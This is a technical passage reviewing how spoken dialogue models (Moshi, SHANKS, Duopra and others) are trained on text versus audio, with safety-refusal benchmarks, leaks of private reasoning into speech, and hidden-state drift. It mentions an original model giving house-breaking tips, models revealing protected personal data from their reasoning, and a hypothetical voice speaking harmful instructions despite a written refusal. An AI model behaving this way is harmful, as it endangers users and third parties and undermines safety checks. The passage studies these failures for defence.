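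The text stream roughly tripled accuracy on all three sets but added one token per frame. In another test, models continued a three-second clip of speech. The text stream lengthened the average transcript from 602 to 1,920 characters, and the words were more plausible, as measured by a separate language model.

The content of Moshi's speech evidently depends on its text, which is a good reason to expect that training the text for content will also affect the voice. But the ablation compares two separately trained models, so it can't measure how often the voice departs from the text.

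*Full-Duplex Interaction with Speech, Expressions and Gestures* (2026) scored Moshi's text and speech outputs separately. Moshi answered 60.8% of Llama Questions correctly in text and 54.5% in speech. On TriviaQA, its accuracy fell from 25.6% in text to 16.7% in speech, a loss of about a third. Misspelled names in the transcripts are unlikely to explain the whole loss, because PersonaPlex, a model built on Moshi, dropped only from 24.5% to 22.8% on the same set.

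### A toxicity test of the text

Moshi's original training included refusals in both streams. Défossez and colleagues generated conversations in which a user asks for something unethical and Moshi declines, turned them into speech, and trained the model to predict both the text and the audio. The loss gave the text token the same weight as all the audio tokens combined.

They then tested the result on ALERT, a set of prompts about topics such as weapons, crime, hate and self-harm. Moshi's safety score was 83.05 out of 100, compared with 99.18 for GPT-4 and 75.45 for Mistral. Défossez and colleagues scored only Moshi's text to make comparison with text models easier, so the score would not reflect a sarcastic tone or speech that differed from the text. They acknowledged that irony and tone can also carry meaning.

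### How Wu and colleagues built their preference pairs

In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) trained Moshi on preferences drawn from its conversations with users. They let many users talk to it about anything they liked, transcribed both sides with word timings, and discarded the users' audio for privacy. Mistral Large 2, a text model, then rated Moshi's replies for helpfulness, safety, accuracy, instruction-following and tone, and for whether Moshi interrupted the user or failed to respond. Because language models are unreliable with timestamps, a program also checked the timing.

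Each low-rated reply became the worse half of a pair. The better half depended on the fault:

- For a content fault, such as a false or unsafe answer, Mistral Large 2 corrected the reply or wrote a new one.
- If Moshi had interrupted, the better version waited until the user had finished. It kept the original words if they were adequate.
- If Moshi had stayed silent, Mistral Large 2 wrote an answer and the researchers placed it after the user's question.

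A text-to-speech model recreated the users' turns with their original timing and spoke the new replies in Moshi's voice. This produced 154,301 pairs with distinct contexts (the "more than 150,000" in the paper's summary). Of these, 57% concerned only timing, 20% only content and 23% both. The final model used a different selection of 93,490 pairs, 73% of which involved content.

### A loss on the text stream alone

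Wu and colleagues' main loss covers only Moshi's text tokens. Moshi receives the audio of each reply as context, but its probabilities for the audio tokens don't enter the loss. This is the Step-Audio Team's text-only DPO loss, except that Wu and colleagues divide the sum for each reply by the reply's length.

In this factorization, the probability of $W_s$ depends on the Temporal Transformer and the text output layer but not on the Depth Transformer, so such a loss gives the Depth Transformer no gradient. Moshi therefore has some weights that text and audio share, as in Mini-Omni, and others that only produce audio, as in a Talker. Text training changes the state $z_s$, which the unchanged Depth Transformer then turns into sound.

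Wu and colleagues also tried including the audio tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of spoken questions and average scores on two safety benchmarks.

| Training | Questions | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Moshi) | 36.1 | 70.9 |
| DPO on text | 39.2 | 77.8 |
| DPO on text and on audio, as two losses | 35.3 | 69.9 |
| DPO on text and audio, as one loss | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| DPO on text, imitation on audio | 34.3 | 78.3 |

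The text-only loss produced the reported gains of 3.1 points on questions and 6.9 on safety. Extending DPO to the audio tokens erased both gains. Training the model to imitate the audio kept the safety gain but lowered accuracy on questions.

Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO on audio failed because they chose the better replies for content and timing, not for sound. The recordings may also have contributed, because many of the better replies came from a text-to-speech model and the worse ones from Moshi itself. Training on audio preferences could have taught the model to tell the two sources apart.

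### How they scored safety, and where the gain came from

The safety benchmarks were ALERT and a spoken version of XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers safe ones. Wu and colleagues transcribed Moshi's speech with a recognizer, then used the WildGuard classifier to label each transcript as a refusal or an answer. The ALERT score rose from 80.0 to 85.3, and the XSTest score rose from 61.8 to 70.4.

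Unlike the original toxicity test, these scores cover the words Moshi spoke. They are the best evidence from Moshi that training on text tokens alone changes the content of the speech. In one example, the original Moshi offered tips on breaking into a house, and the trained version declined. The scores still don't measure tone. Wu and colleagues also don't compare the text and speech of individual replies, so if Moshi refused in text but said something else aloud, that would count only as an ordinary failure. The gain was uneven across topics, and the score on questions about drugs fell slightly, to about 0.6 out of 1.

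The kind of training pair had an unexpected effect. The last column shows how many words Moshi said before a run of 20 padding tokens, which lasts 1.6 seconds.

| Training pairs | Number | Questions | Safety | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content faults only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Silences only | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
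| Final selection | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

Content pairs alone made Moshi slightly less safe by these measures, and pairs about unwanted silence produced almost all of the gain. One possible reason is that Moshi became more talkative, and fuller answers may be easier to classify. That can't explain the whole gain, because DPO without the division by length raised safety to 75.4 on the final selection while Moshi said only 24.1 words. Another reason is that Moshi also learned content from the silence pairs. Mistral Large 2 wrote the preferred replies in these pairs, and some of them probably declined a request. There were also more than twice as many silence pairs as content pairs.

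### Side effects on the voice

When Wu and colleagues trained Moshi with the text-only loss on content pairs alone, it also became worse at handling silence from the user and occasionally made noises. They noticed these problems by talking to the model, since scores based on transcripts can miss them.

They also measured how well the speech matched the text, using word error rate (WER). In the voice used in the training pairs, WER fell from 5.70% to 4.89%. They then used the same pairs to train a version of Moshi with a slightly different voice. Its safety score rose by 11 points, but its WER worsened from 3.78% to 5.88%. Early experiments with a very different voice suggested that training might fail altogether.

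The likely cause is that Moshi's text predictions depend on its earlier audio. During training, the second model processed recordings in a voice that wasn't its own, and the loss adjusted $z_s$ for that situation. Training only the text stream can therefore harm the speech, as the update that improved the refusals also made the voice less faithful to the text.

The human evaluation doesn't show how much the sound changed, because annotators rated transcripts of the conversations, 99 per model. They preferred the trained version in conversations of about 30 seconds, but results for longer ones were mixed.

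### Three later choices of where the loss acts

Later developers had the same choice of tokens as Wu and colleagues, and they also had to decide whether to judge the text or the sound. Chen and colleagues tested their WavAlign method on two models that produce text and speech with shared weights. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that transcribes the user, writes a reply and then speaks it. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) returned to Moshi to improve its timing.

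| Method | Tokens in the preference loss | What the judgement is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Text | Transcripts and timing |
| Chen and colleagues | Text, with imitation on text and speech | The spoken reply |
| Arora and colleagues, for content | Text | The written reply |
| Arora and colleagues, for sound | Speech | Recordings of one written reply |
| Ohashi and colleagues | Text | Timing of the audio and a transcript |

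**WavAlign** is the hybrid method that scored highest on VStyle in Chen and colleagues' comparison. It combines reinforcement learning on text tokens with imitation of example replies. The reinforcement learning uses GRPO, a forerunner of GSPO that measures how much the model has changed at each token. The reward is Gemini-2.5-Pro's score for the audio of each reply.

The balance between the two parts varied during training. The preference part got more weight when at least one reply in the group was acceptable and the scores differed widely. When all the replies got the same score, the preference part's weight moved toward zero, and the model learned mostly by imitation.

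With this changing balance and the preference loss applied only to text tokens, VITA-Audio averaged 55.2 on reasoning and instruction tests and scored 2.92 on VStyle. When the preference loss was applied to all tokens, the scores were 48.8 and 2.50. In a blind comparison with the original model, raters found the WavAlign version more natural in 66% of cases and less natural in 20%.

GRPO on text tokens without imitation barely changed the VStyle average, and acoustic control fell from 2.26 to 2.21. The judge scored the speech, but the loss was on text tokens, so training could mainly change the words. Imitation alone raised acoustic control to 2.34, and combining it with GRPO raised it to 2.55.

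**Multi-reward AI feedback.** Arora and colleagues kept judgements about content and sound apart. Their starting point is that the log-probability of a spoken reply splits approximately into two terms:

$$\log p(\text{speech} \mid x) \approx \log p(t \mid x) + \log p(\text{speech} \mid x, t)$$

For content, the model wrote ten replies $t$ to each turn $x$ of a recorded phone conversation. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated their coherence and relevance, and DPO trained only the first term. Adding the speech tokens or imitation of speech to this loss did not improve the results further. For sound, the model spoke one written reply ten times. The better and worse recordings were chosen by an automatic measure of audio quality, by WER, or by comparison with the emotion of the human speaker. DPO then trained only the second term. Both recordings in a pair had the same text, so this training did not reward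 changes in wording.

Each kind of training improved what it targeted. Training on content pairs cut the share of poorly rated replies from 10.2% to 7.1%. Audio quality pairs raised the quality score from 2.16 to 3.06, and intelligibility pairs lowered the WER from 6.1% to 3.3%. Training on all three kinds of pairs together brought the WER down to 1.0%. The system also generates ten recordings of every reply and plays the one that best matches its text, so the WER of a single recording is probably higher. Adding emotion pairs raised the WER to 1.7%, and the combined model matched human emotion less well than the model before this training.

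**Interactivity training.** Ohashi and colleagues trained Moshi and PersonaPlex with GRPO on text tokens only. Rewards based on the generated audio were higher for staying silent while the user paused, replying promptly, making well-timed sounds such as "mm-hm", and recovering quickly when the user interrupted. Because a model can reply quickly without saying anything useful, a judge also scored a transcript of the speech for relevance and naturalness. According to Kyutai's model card for the released version, the training data had up to 2,000 short clips of human conversation for each of the four skills.

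With clips from Seamless Interaction, a large set of recorded conversations, Moshi's delay after an interruption fell from 1.38 to 0.41 seconds. It also spoke during fewer of the user's pauses, 31% instead of 45% in one test. The rated relevance of its replies after an interruption rose from 3.44 to 3.63 out of 5. This improvement required the judge. In an experiment with clips from Fisher, a collection of phone calls, relevance was 3.58 with the judge, but without it was 3.05, lower than the original Moshi's score.

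None of the rewards concerned safety, but training on Fisher lowered PersonaPlex's score on a set of safety conversations from 3.26 to 3.00. After training on Seamless Interaction, the score was 3.28. Ohashi and colleagues suspect that the friendly, cooperative style of Fisher's phone calls weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Applying a training loss to text can evidently make the spoken responses less safe as readily as it can make them safer.

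### When the text is enough

Training the text stream carries over to speech when the text tokens determine the behavior being trained and the voice continues to follow them. Moshi's text determines most of its words and, through padding, when it speaks, so text-only losses improved both its spoken refusals and its timing. The voice can stop following the text even when the text determines the behavior, as partly happened in the version of Moshi with a different voice. Developers therefore need to measure the match between text and speech again after training the text, in every voice they offer.

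An audio term is needed when recordings of the same text differ in ways that matter, such as pronunciation, tone, audio quality, or whether the voice follows a written refusal. The term also has to suit its purpose. Wu and colleagues' DPO on audio did harm because its pairs, unlike Arora and colleagues', didn't isolate a difference in sound. WavAlign avoided the problem by training the model to imitate recordings instead.

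Judging the audio isn't enough if the loss acts only on text. Suppose Moshi writes a refusal but speaks harmful instructions, and a safety judge reads a transcript of the speech. The reply gets a low reward, so a text-only loss would make the correct written refusal less likely and leave the Depth Transformer, which produced the wrong spoken words, unchanged. Developers could instead record several spoken versions of the same written refusal to a dangerous request, then train the audio tokens with a preference loss that favors the recordings that match the text. Arora and colleagues' intelligibility pairs already have this form, but they come from everyday phone conversations, which rarely call for a refusal.

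## SHANKS and think-aloud models: reasoning that should stay unspoken

Before or while answering a hard question, some voice models write out step-by-step reasoning that the user is not supposed to hear. This reasoning improves the answer but would take too long to say aloud. It can also contain information that the answer should leave out. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, told text models to protect other people's records. Depending on the model, the protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3–49% of complete replies.

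Developers can easily withhold the reasoning tokens from the Talker. But the Thinker's reply is conditioned on that reasoning, so the reply's hidden states may still carry some of that reasoning to the Talker.

### How SHANKS keeps its reasoning silent

SHANKS is a modified Qwen2.5-Omni, whose Thinker originally passed every token it generated, and its hidden state, to the Talker. The researchers fine-tuned the Thinker to put its private reasoning between opening and closing markers. The program then passes only the reply's tokens and their hidden states to the Talker.

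The model reasons while the user is still talking. The program cuts the user's speech into chunks of four seconds, and the Thinker writes a block of reasoning about each chunk while the user speaks the next one. Four seconds is enough for about 320 tokens. If a block is unfinished when the time is up, the program inserts the closing marker itself. With $x_i$ for the chunks of speech, $c_i$ for the blocks of reasoning and $t$ for the reply, the Thinker's context is

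$$x_1,\, c_1,\, x_2,\, c_2,\, \ldots,\, x_N,\, c_N,\, t$$

One version of SHANKS acts as a math tutor that interrupts students when they make a mistake. It interrupted 84.8% of 1,140 wrong solutions and 30.6% of 1,280 correct ones. A version that decided without reasoning interrupted 13.8% of the wrong solutions. GPT-4o judged 63.9% of SHANKS's interruptions of wrong solutions to be valid, compared with 26.8% of those made without reasoning. Another version of SHANKS, which books travel through online tools, made 56.9% of the required calls correctly before the user had finished speaking.

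### What the reply's hidden states still carry

Write $x$ for all of the user's speech and $c$ for all of the private reasoning. By the time the Thinker computes the hidden state for the $k$-th token of the reply, it has read both:

$$h_k = \text{Thinker}(x,\, c,\, t_{\le k})$$

The speech therefore follows $p(s \mid t, h(x,c,t))$. Even if the Talker doesn't receive the tokens of $c$, they still affect $h$.

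Suppose a student says 12 plus 7 is 18. The tutor's private reasoning gives the correct sum, 19, but the tutor replies only "Check that last sum again," so that the student can find the answer. If the reasoning had wrongly given 17, the tutor could have replied with the same words, but the reply's hidden states would almost surely have been different. This follows from the theorem that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for text prompts, although rounding the model's numbers to save memory can break the guarantee.

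A difference in the hidden states doesn't mean that the Talker can recover the sum from them. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm needs the hidden state at every position, and in SHANKS the Talker doesn't receive the states at the reasoning positions. Recovering a text from its final state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. The Talker was also trained on recordings that match their text, which would have done little to teach it to extract a hidden sum. The reasoning seems more likely to affect the Talker's tone, for example by making it sound more confident when the reasoning has found a clear error, than to make it say "nineteen".

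Private reasoning might also reach the Talker through the hidden states of the user's speech. *SHANKS* describes the Talker's input as the reply and its hidden states, but Qwen2.5-Omni's released code also passes on the hidden states of the prompt. If SHANKS kept that code, the Talker would also receive states for the user's speech, and those for every chunk after the first could carry information from the reasoning that came before it. Qwen3-Omni would have the same problem if it reasoned while listening, because its Talker receives hidden states for the user's audio.

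*SHANKS* does not report any reasoning leaking into the speech, or any test for it. GPT-4o judged the replies as text or transcripts, rating whether an interruption was valid or whether an answer was correct and complete. A few stray words from the reasoning would probably not have changed those ratings, and a change of tone could not have, since GPT-4o did not hear the audio. The researchers would probably have noticed the voice reading out whole blocks of reasoning, but they could easily have missed a subtler leak.

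### Reasoning written in the wrong place

Selecting tokens works only if the Thinker keeps its reasoning out of the reply, and text models sometimes fail at this. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found reasoning in the final answers of reasoning models 5.55% of the time on average, and 26.4% for the worst model. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 ended its reasoning and refused to reveal the user's age, but then started reasoning again in the answer and stated the age. A program like the one in SHANKS would pass all that text to the Talker, which would read the age aloud even if it received no hidden states.

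Newer models do better, but the smaller ones still show more of these faults. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,415 questions about images, chosen to provoke such faults, and had another model check only the final answers. With reasoning switched on, text that looked like leaked reasoning appeared in none of GPT-5.5's answers, 1.9% of Claude Opus 4.8's, 8.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's and 11.2% of Qwen3.5-4B's. The Thinkers in this section have 3 to 7 billion parameters, so the small models' rates are more relevant, although ordinary questions would probably cause fewer faults.

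Training on the text can make this kind of leak more or less common. When the same researchers rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model only for correct answers, with reasoning switched off, the share of answers with leaked reasoning rose from 23.4% to 31.5%. When they added a small penalty for leaked reasoning and similar faults, the share was 17.2%.

### Other ways to separate reasoning from speech

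Mini-Omni-Reasoner, InterRS and Meta's think-aloud model also reason without voicing all of it.

| Model | How the program finds the text to voice | What the speech decoder reads |
|---|---|---|
| SHANKS | Markers around the reasoning | Reply tokens and their hidden states |
| Mini-Omni-Reasoner | Fixed positions | Reply tokens, according to its formula |
| InterRS | Markers at each switch | Reply text |
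| Think-aloud model | Separate module for progress reports | Text embeddings and hidden states |

In Mini-Omni-Reasoner, the Thinker generates two reply tokens, then eight reasoning tokens, and repeats. Xie and colleagues chose this ratio because a 3-billion-parameter model generates about 100 tokens a second, and 20 reply tokens a second are enough for continuous speech.

Without markers between reasoning and reply, the model drifted from the ratio, and when it had to predict the markers itself, it often misplaced them. A marker off by one position would send a reasoning token to the Talker. Xie and colleagues therefore left the markers out of the training loss and had the program insert them at fixed points.

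They then froze the Thinker and trained a new Talker, which reads only reply tokens in their formula. If the formula is complete, the reasoning can affect the speech only through the wording of the reply, and the gap in SHANKS disappears. But they use the same formula for thinker-talker models in general, including Qwen2.5-Omni, whose Talker does read hidden states. The formula may therefore omit hidden states for simplicity.

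On Spoken-MQA, a set of spoken math problems, Mini-Omni-Reasoner answered 68.6% correctly, up from 63.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni it started from. Its replies averaged 42.9 words, compared with 116.1 for a Qwen2.5-Omni model that spoke its reasoning aloud. Xie and colleagues do not report word error rate, sound quality or any test for leaked reasoning.

**InterRS.** Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-while-speaking*, alternate longer segments of reasoning and reply, with about four times as much reasoning as reply. They trained only the Thinker of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, first by fine-tuning on about 12,000 math and logic problems and then by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward has three parts, for a correct final answer, for fluent replies and for the format. The format score for reasoning segment $i$ depends on its length $L_i$ in words and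 a target length $L^*$:

$$R_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left(\frac{L_i - L^*}{L^*/2}\right)^2\right)$$

If the target is 20 words, a 25-word segment scores 0.75 and a 30-word segment scores 0. The whole format score drops to zero if a marker is missing or if two reasoning segments appear in a row, so the training directly encourages the model to keep its reasoning separate from its reply.

An earlier version of the model could still let private reasoning into its reply. When asked for the age of a boy's sister, it called her age five years ago $x$ in its reasoning, then told the user that the siblings' combined age had been "12 + x" without explaining what $x$ was. After training on more conversational data and with the fluency reward, the model no longer did this in the published example. All three rewards use only text, so they could correct this fault but not one that occurred only in the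 audio.

InterRS averaged 49.3% on four sets of math and logic problems. A version that finished all its reasoning before speaking scored 51.1%, and one that answered immediately with a short spoken explanation scored 36.9%. DeepSeek-V3 rated the fluency of the replies at 1.83 out of 2, based on the joined text rather than the audio. Du and colleagues describe sending the reply segments to a text-to-speech engine. If that engine takes only text as input, it receives none of the model's hidden states.

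### Speaking while the model reasons

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* describes a model that deliberately voices a little of its reasoning. Its Thinker, which started from Qwen2.5-Omni, reasons at length in the background. Meanwhile, a second language model with half a billion parameters writes short progress reports for the Talker to say. The Talker reads the text embedding plus a projected hidden state $r$, whose source switches between the two phases:

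$$r = \begin{cases} P_1(h^{\text{small}}) & \text{during the reasoning} \\ P_2(h^{\text{Thinker}}) & \text{during the final reply} \end{cases}$$

Here $h^{\text{small}}$ and $h^{\text{Thinker}}$ are hidden states of the small model and the Thinker, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are separate projectors. The switch keeps the Talker from reading the Thinker's states at its reasoning tokens. In both phases, however, the Talker reads states from a network that has already processed some of the reasoning, except during the first report, which comes before the reasoning starts.

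The small model receives the Thinker's hidden states for the reasoning through a projector and never reads the reasoning as text, yet it can put parts of it into words. In one illustrative example, it tells the user that a distance in the question is "64 feet, not 64 seconds", a wrong conclusion that the Thinker had just reached. A small network can therefore be trained to turn the hidden states for private reasoning into statements about that reasoning. But SHANKS's Talker has had no such training, and it receives only the hidden states for the reply.

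Progress reports also create a safety problem that doesn't depend on hidden states. The first report comes before any reasoning, so the voice could say "Okay, let me work out how to make that" in response to a dangerous request that the Thinker then refuses. Training only the Thinker to refuse would not change the small model's weights, so developers would need to train the small model to refuse as well, or filter its reports before the Talker voices them.

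Thinking aloud lowers accuracy only slightly. The model answered 87.6% of the word problems in Spoken-MQA correctly, compared with 88.5% for a version that reasoned in silence first and 74.5% for one that didn't reason. The average silence during reasoning fell from 12.82 to 0.36 seconds. Its speech scored 4.95 on an automatic measure of naturalness, compared with 4.65 for Qwen2.5-Omni, but the two models also have different Talkers. In 85.3% of blind comparisons, annotators preferred the think-aloud model to one that stayed silent while reasoning.

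### Does the reasoning change the spoken words?

The researchers aimed to keep the raw reasoning hidden, but they report no test for leaks. They did score text and speech separately on factual questions, which offers an indirect check. The table gives the average accuracy on Web Questions and TriviaQA.

| Version | Text | Speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 36.7% | 34.1% | 2.6 points |
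| Silent reasoning, then reply | 42.3% | 39.8% | 2.5 points |
| Think-aloud | 42.3% | 39.5% | 2.8 points |

The loss of correct answers between text and speech is about the same with and without reasoning. If private reasoning often replaced words in the spoken reply, the models that reason should lose more, so frequent substitutions seem unlikely. But the test counts a reply as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere, so it wouldn't detect extra words from the reasoning or a change of tone.

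A direct test of whether private reasoning affects the speech would keep the user's question and the written reply fixed, change only the reasoning before the reply, and compare many recordings of each version. None of the four papers reports such a test. Their methods reliably control which text the program sends to be voiced, as long as the Thinker has kept its reasoning out of that text. In SHANKS and the think-aloud model, the speech decoder also takes hidden states as input, and only measurements of the speech can show how much of the reasoning reaches it.

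## Duopra: retraining the Thinker changes the Talker's input

Training only the Thinker changes both what it writes and the hidden states that the Talker reads. Chen and colleagues measured both effects in Duopra, a voice model that researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tencent and other institutions described in November 2026. They trained the Thinker to use software tools, such as a flight tracker or a shopping cart. This changed the Talker's input even when the text was identical, and retraining a small projector reduced the number of wrong words. The study is evidence about Thinker-only training in general, but its rewards concerned tool use and conversation, so it did not test training a model to refuse.

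### A sum with a normalized hidden state

Duopra starts from Realtime-Venus-Audio, a 9-billion-parameter model from Ant Group and Tsinghua University that can listen while it speaks. The model processes a conversation one second at a time. Each second, the Thinker takes in the user's latest audio and any results from tools, then decides whether to listen or speak. It may write text for the Talker to voice, and it can also write a private action, such as a request for a flight's status. The program hides private actions from the Talker, but they stay in the Thinker's context, so they can affect the hidden states of later spoken words, as the private reasoning in SHANKS can.

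For the $j$-th spoken token $t_j$, the Talker's conditioning is

$$c_j = e(t_j) + \frac{P(h_j)}{\lVert P(h_j)\rVert}$$

Here $e(t_j)$ is the token's embedding and $h_j$ is the Thinker's hidden state at that token, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The projector $P$ is a two-layer network that turns the hidden state into 768 numbers, the size of the Talker's input. Dividing the projected vector by its length, $\lVert P(h_j)\rVert$, scales it to length one.

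Because of this normalization, only the direction of the projected state matters. In LLaMA-Omni 2, the network that processes the hidden state can give it more influence by outputting larger numbers, but in Duopra it can't. The hidden state's relative contribution depends on the length of the embedding it is added to. If the embedding also had a length of one, the two would contribute equally, and if it had a length of ten, the hidden state would be a small correction.

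Other models use similar sums, including the one in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*. In *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, Cui, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that the large language model has already determined the rhythm and intonation that suit the context, so a speech decoder of only about 0.3 billion parameters can focus on producing the sounds. The decoder therefore depends on the language model continuing to encode those choices in the same way.

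### Two stages of training for the Thinker

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the Thinker on 12,800 example sessions. About 60% of these demonstrated tasks, and the rest were dialogues meant to preserve the model's existing abilities. The loss covered everything the Thinker generates, including spoken text, private actions and the tokens that control when it speaks. They did not train the projector or the Talker.

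The second stage was reinforcement learning, again on the Thinker alone. The model attempted each task eight times with the same recorded user audio and simulated tools. On the harder tasks, the reward was up to 1.2 for completing the whole request with an answer that the tool results supported, and −0.95 for inventing a result. Training used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

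A text model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged the answers' accuracy from the Thinker's public text and the tool results, without the audio. It also flagged replies whose text included internal tool names or code. The timing rewards came from a log of when the model spoke or acted. A reply that the Talker garbled would have earned the same reward as a clear one, so nothing in this stage discouraged changes that made the speech worse.

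Training raised the session completion rate from 4.7% for the original model to 44.7% for Duopra in a test with 100 recorded requests, each run three times. Both models used the same helper model to carry out the requests.

### Why new text requires new hidden states

Chen and colleagues kept the Thinker's output matrix fixed in both stages. With the matrix fixed, the hidden state determines how likely one word is relative to another, as with "Sorry" and "Sure" in Qwen2.5-Omni. The Thinker could therefore learn to write something different only by computing different hidden states. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses the same relation between hidden states and relative word probabilities to describe the effect of DPO.

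Suppose a user asks for a laptop, then corrects this to a tablet. The Thinker writes "I will search for a", and the hidden state at "a" determines whether "tablet" or "laptop" is more likely to follow. Training that favors "tablet" has to change that state. If Duopra's Talker reads the final layer, as Qwen2.5-Omni's does, it receives the changed state while voicing "a", even though the word is the same as before training.

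The argument applies whatever the training rewards. Training a Thinker to write "Sorry" rather than "Sure" would also have to change the hidden state before that word, unless the developers let the output matrix change. But the argument doesn't show how much of the change in the hidden state reaches the Talker, because the projector reduces 4,096 numbers to 768 and could discard that change.

### How far the Talker's input moved

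To measure the drift, Chen and colleagues replayed 2,000 sessions with identical context. They used cosine similarity to compare the conditioning from each trained version with that from Realtime-Venus-Audio. The last column converts each mean cosine into an angle.

| Thinker | Projector | Mean cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Original | 0.935 | 20.8° |
| After reinforcement learning | Original | 0.929 | 21.7° |
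| After reinforcement learning | Repaired | 0.974 | 13.1° |

A two-dimensional example shows what these numbers mean. Let the original direction be $(1, 0)$ and the new one $(0.93, 0.37)$, both with a length of about one. Their cosine is

$$1 \times 0.93 + 0 \times 0.37 = 0.93$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 21.6 degrees. Someone who walked 100 meters in the new direction would end up 93 meters along the original line and 37 meters to one side of it. At a cosine of 0.974, they would be only 23 meters to the side.

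Whether a drift of 22 degrees is large depends on how much the Talker's inputs normally differ from each other. It is small compared with the angle between two random directions in the 768-dimensional input space, which are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine typically within a few hundredths of zero. But real hidden states are not random, and those for different words or tones may also have high cosines with each other. If a calm and an irritated delivery of the same word normally differed by 15 degrees, the drift would be large. Chen and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so the error rates are a better guide to whether the drift matters.

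The hidden states themselves may also have drifted more than the table suggests. The conditioning includes the token's embedding, which training does not change and which would mask part of the drift. If the embedding had length one and was at right angles to the projected states, a cosine of 0.929 for the sum would mean that the projected states had turned by about 31 degrees. However, the cosines may cover only the projected states, since Chen and colleagues report nearly the same figures (0.930 before the repair and 0.973 after) on the data they used to validate the projector.

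Most of the drift appeared during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning reduced the cosine by only 0.006, perhaps because it trained small added matrices instead of all the layers and included a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. This reduction corresponds to one more degree of drift, but reinforcement learning could have turned the conditioning by more than that. For example, a turn at right angles to the earlier drift would have to be about six degrees to reduce the cosine by the same amount.

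### Repairing the projector

The third stage leaves the Thinker and the Talker fixed and trains only the projector, which has 3.7 million parameters, about 0.04% of the model. Chen and colleagues ran the original and the trained Thinker on the same sessions and saved both hidden states at 35,154 spoken tokens. The original Thinker and projector supply the target for each token:

$$u_j^0 = \frac{P_0(h_j^{\text{orig}})}{\lVert P_0(h_j^{\text{orig}})\rVert}$$

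The new projector reads the trained Thinker's state and produces $u_j$, normalized in the same way. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_j\big[1 - \cos(u_j, u_j^0)\big] + \lambda \lVert \phi - \phi_0 \rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the projector's weights, $\phi_0$ for their original values, and $\lambda$ is 0.01.

The first term starts at about 0.07 and is zero when the new and old directions match. The second term penalizes large changes to the projector. If each of its 3.7 million weights moved by 0.001, the squared changes would add up to about 3.7 and the penalty would be 0.037, more than half of the first term's initial value.

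The loss trains the projector to reproduce the original conditioning from the new hidden states, on the assumption that the original conditioning was good. It uses no recordings, transcripts or judgements of the speech.

How well this can work depends on how the hidden states changed. Suppose training had added the same vector $\delta$ to every state. The projector's first layer computes $Wh + b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector, and replacing $b$ with $b - W\delta$ would cancel the shift exactly:

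$$W(h + \delta) + (b - W\delta) = Wh + b$$

The repair would then need to change only the 768 numbers in $b$. Changes that vary from one context to the next are harder to reverse, because the projector has to infer the old state from the new one. The remaining gap between 0.974 and 1 suggests the drift was more than a constant shift, although the penalty on the weights may also have prevented a closer match.

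### The same text with two projectors

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the repair made the speech clearer. They had the model speak 221 fixed utterances with each projector, keeping the trained Thinker, text, timing, voice and synthesis settings the same.

| Measure | Original projector | Repaired projector | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character error rate, Chinese | 6.01% | 2.58% | 57% |
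| Word error rate, English | 9.74% | 7.66% | 21% |

The repair cut errors from about 370 to 159 in the 6,156 Chinese characters and from about 276 to 217 in the 2,833 English words. The voice also became slightly more similar to the model's native voice.

This is direct evidence that the hidden-state input affects which words listeners hear. The written reply and the Talker's weights were identical in both conditions. Only the vector added to each token's embedding differed, and this changed more than 200 Chinese characters in the transcripts. Freeze-Omni's ablation is consistent with this, but the two versions it compared also differed in their layers and training data.

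The size of the improvement is less certain. Chen and colleagues trained four projectors and used these same utterances to choose one, so they caution that the result is not an independent test. Picking the best of four can make a repair look better than it is, though that is unlikely to explain a 57% reduction on its own. The comparison also leaves out the original Thinker, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors come from retraining it. The English error rate of 7.66% may be close to the original model's rate.

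A smaller comparison, using 88 samples with fixed text, does include the original model, Realtime-Venus-Audio. It compares that model's error rate with those of two versions of Duopra, one from partway through reinforcement learning with the original projector still in place, and the final one with the repaired projector. Realtime-Venus-Audio and the earlier Duopra share a projector, so the difference between their error rates reflects the change in the Thinker. The two Duopra versions differ in both the Thinker and the projector, so Chen and colleagues note that these samples can't isolate the effect of the repair. The test with 221 utterances is therefore the stronger evidence for that effect.

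Chen and colleagues don't break the errors down by kind, so the rates could reflect slurred, skipped, repeated or substituted words. Example sessions from the finished model include errors in order numbers. A user asked about order "B-O-B", and a transcript of the spoken answer reads "Your order B B is out for delivery." In another session, the model repeated order number P0999 with an extra 9. The speech recognizer or the Thinker could have introduced these errors instead of the Talker.

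None of these tests found speech that revealed hidden information or contradicted a refusal. The errors probably arose because the Talker received vectors that differed from those it was trained on. The results show that the hidden states can change the spoken words, but not that they can make the Talker express a different message.

### Training the Thinker is not neutral for speech

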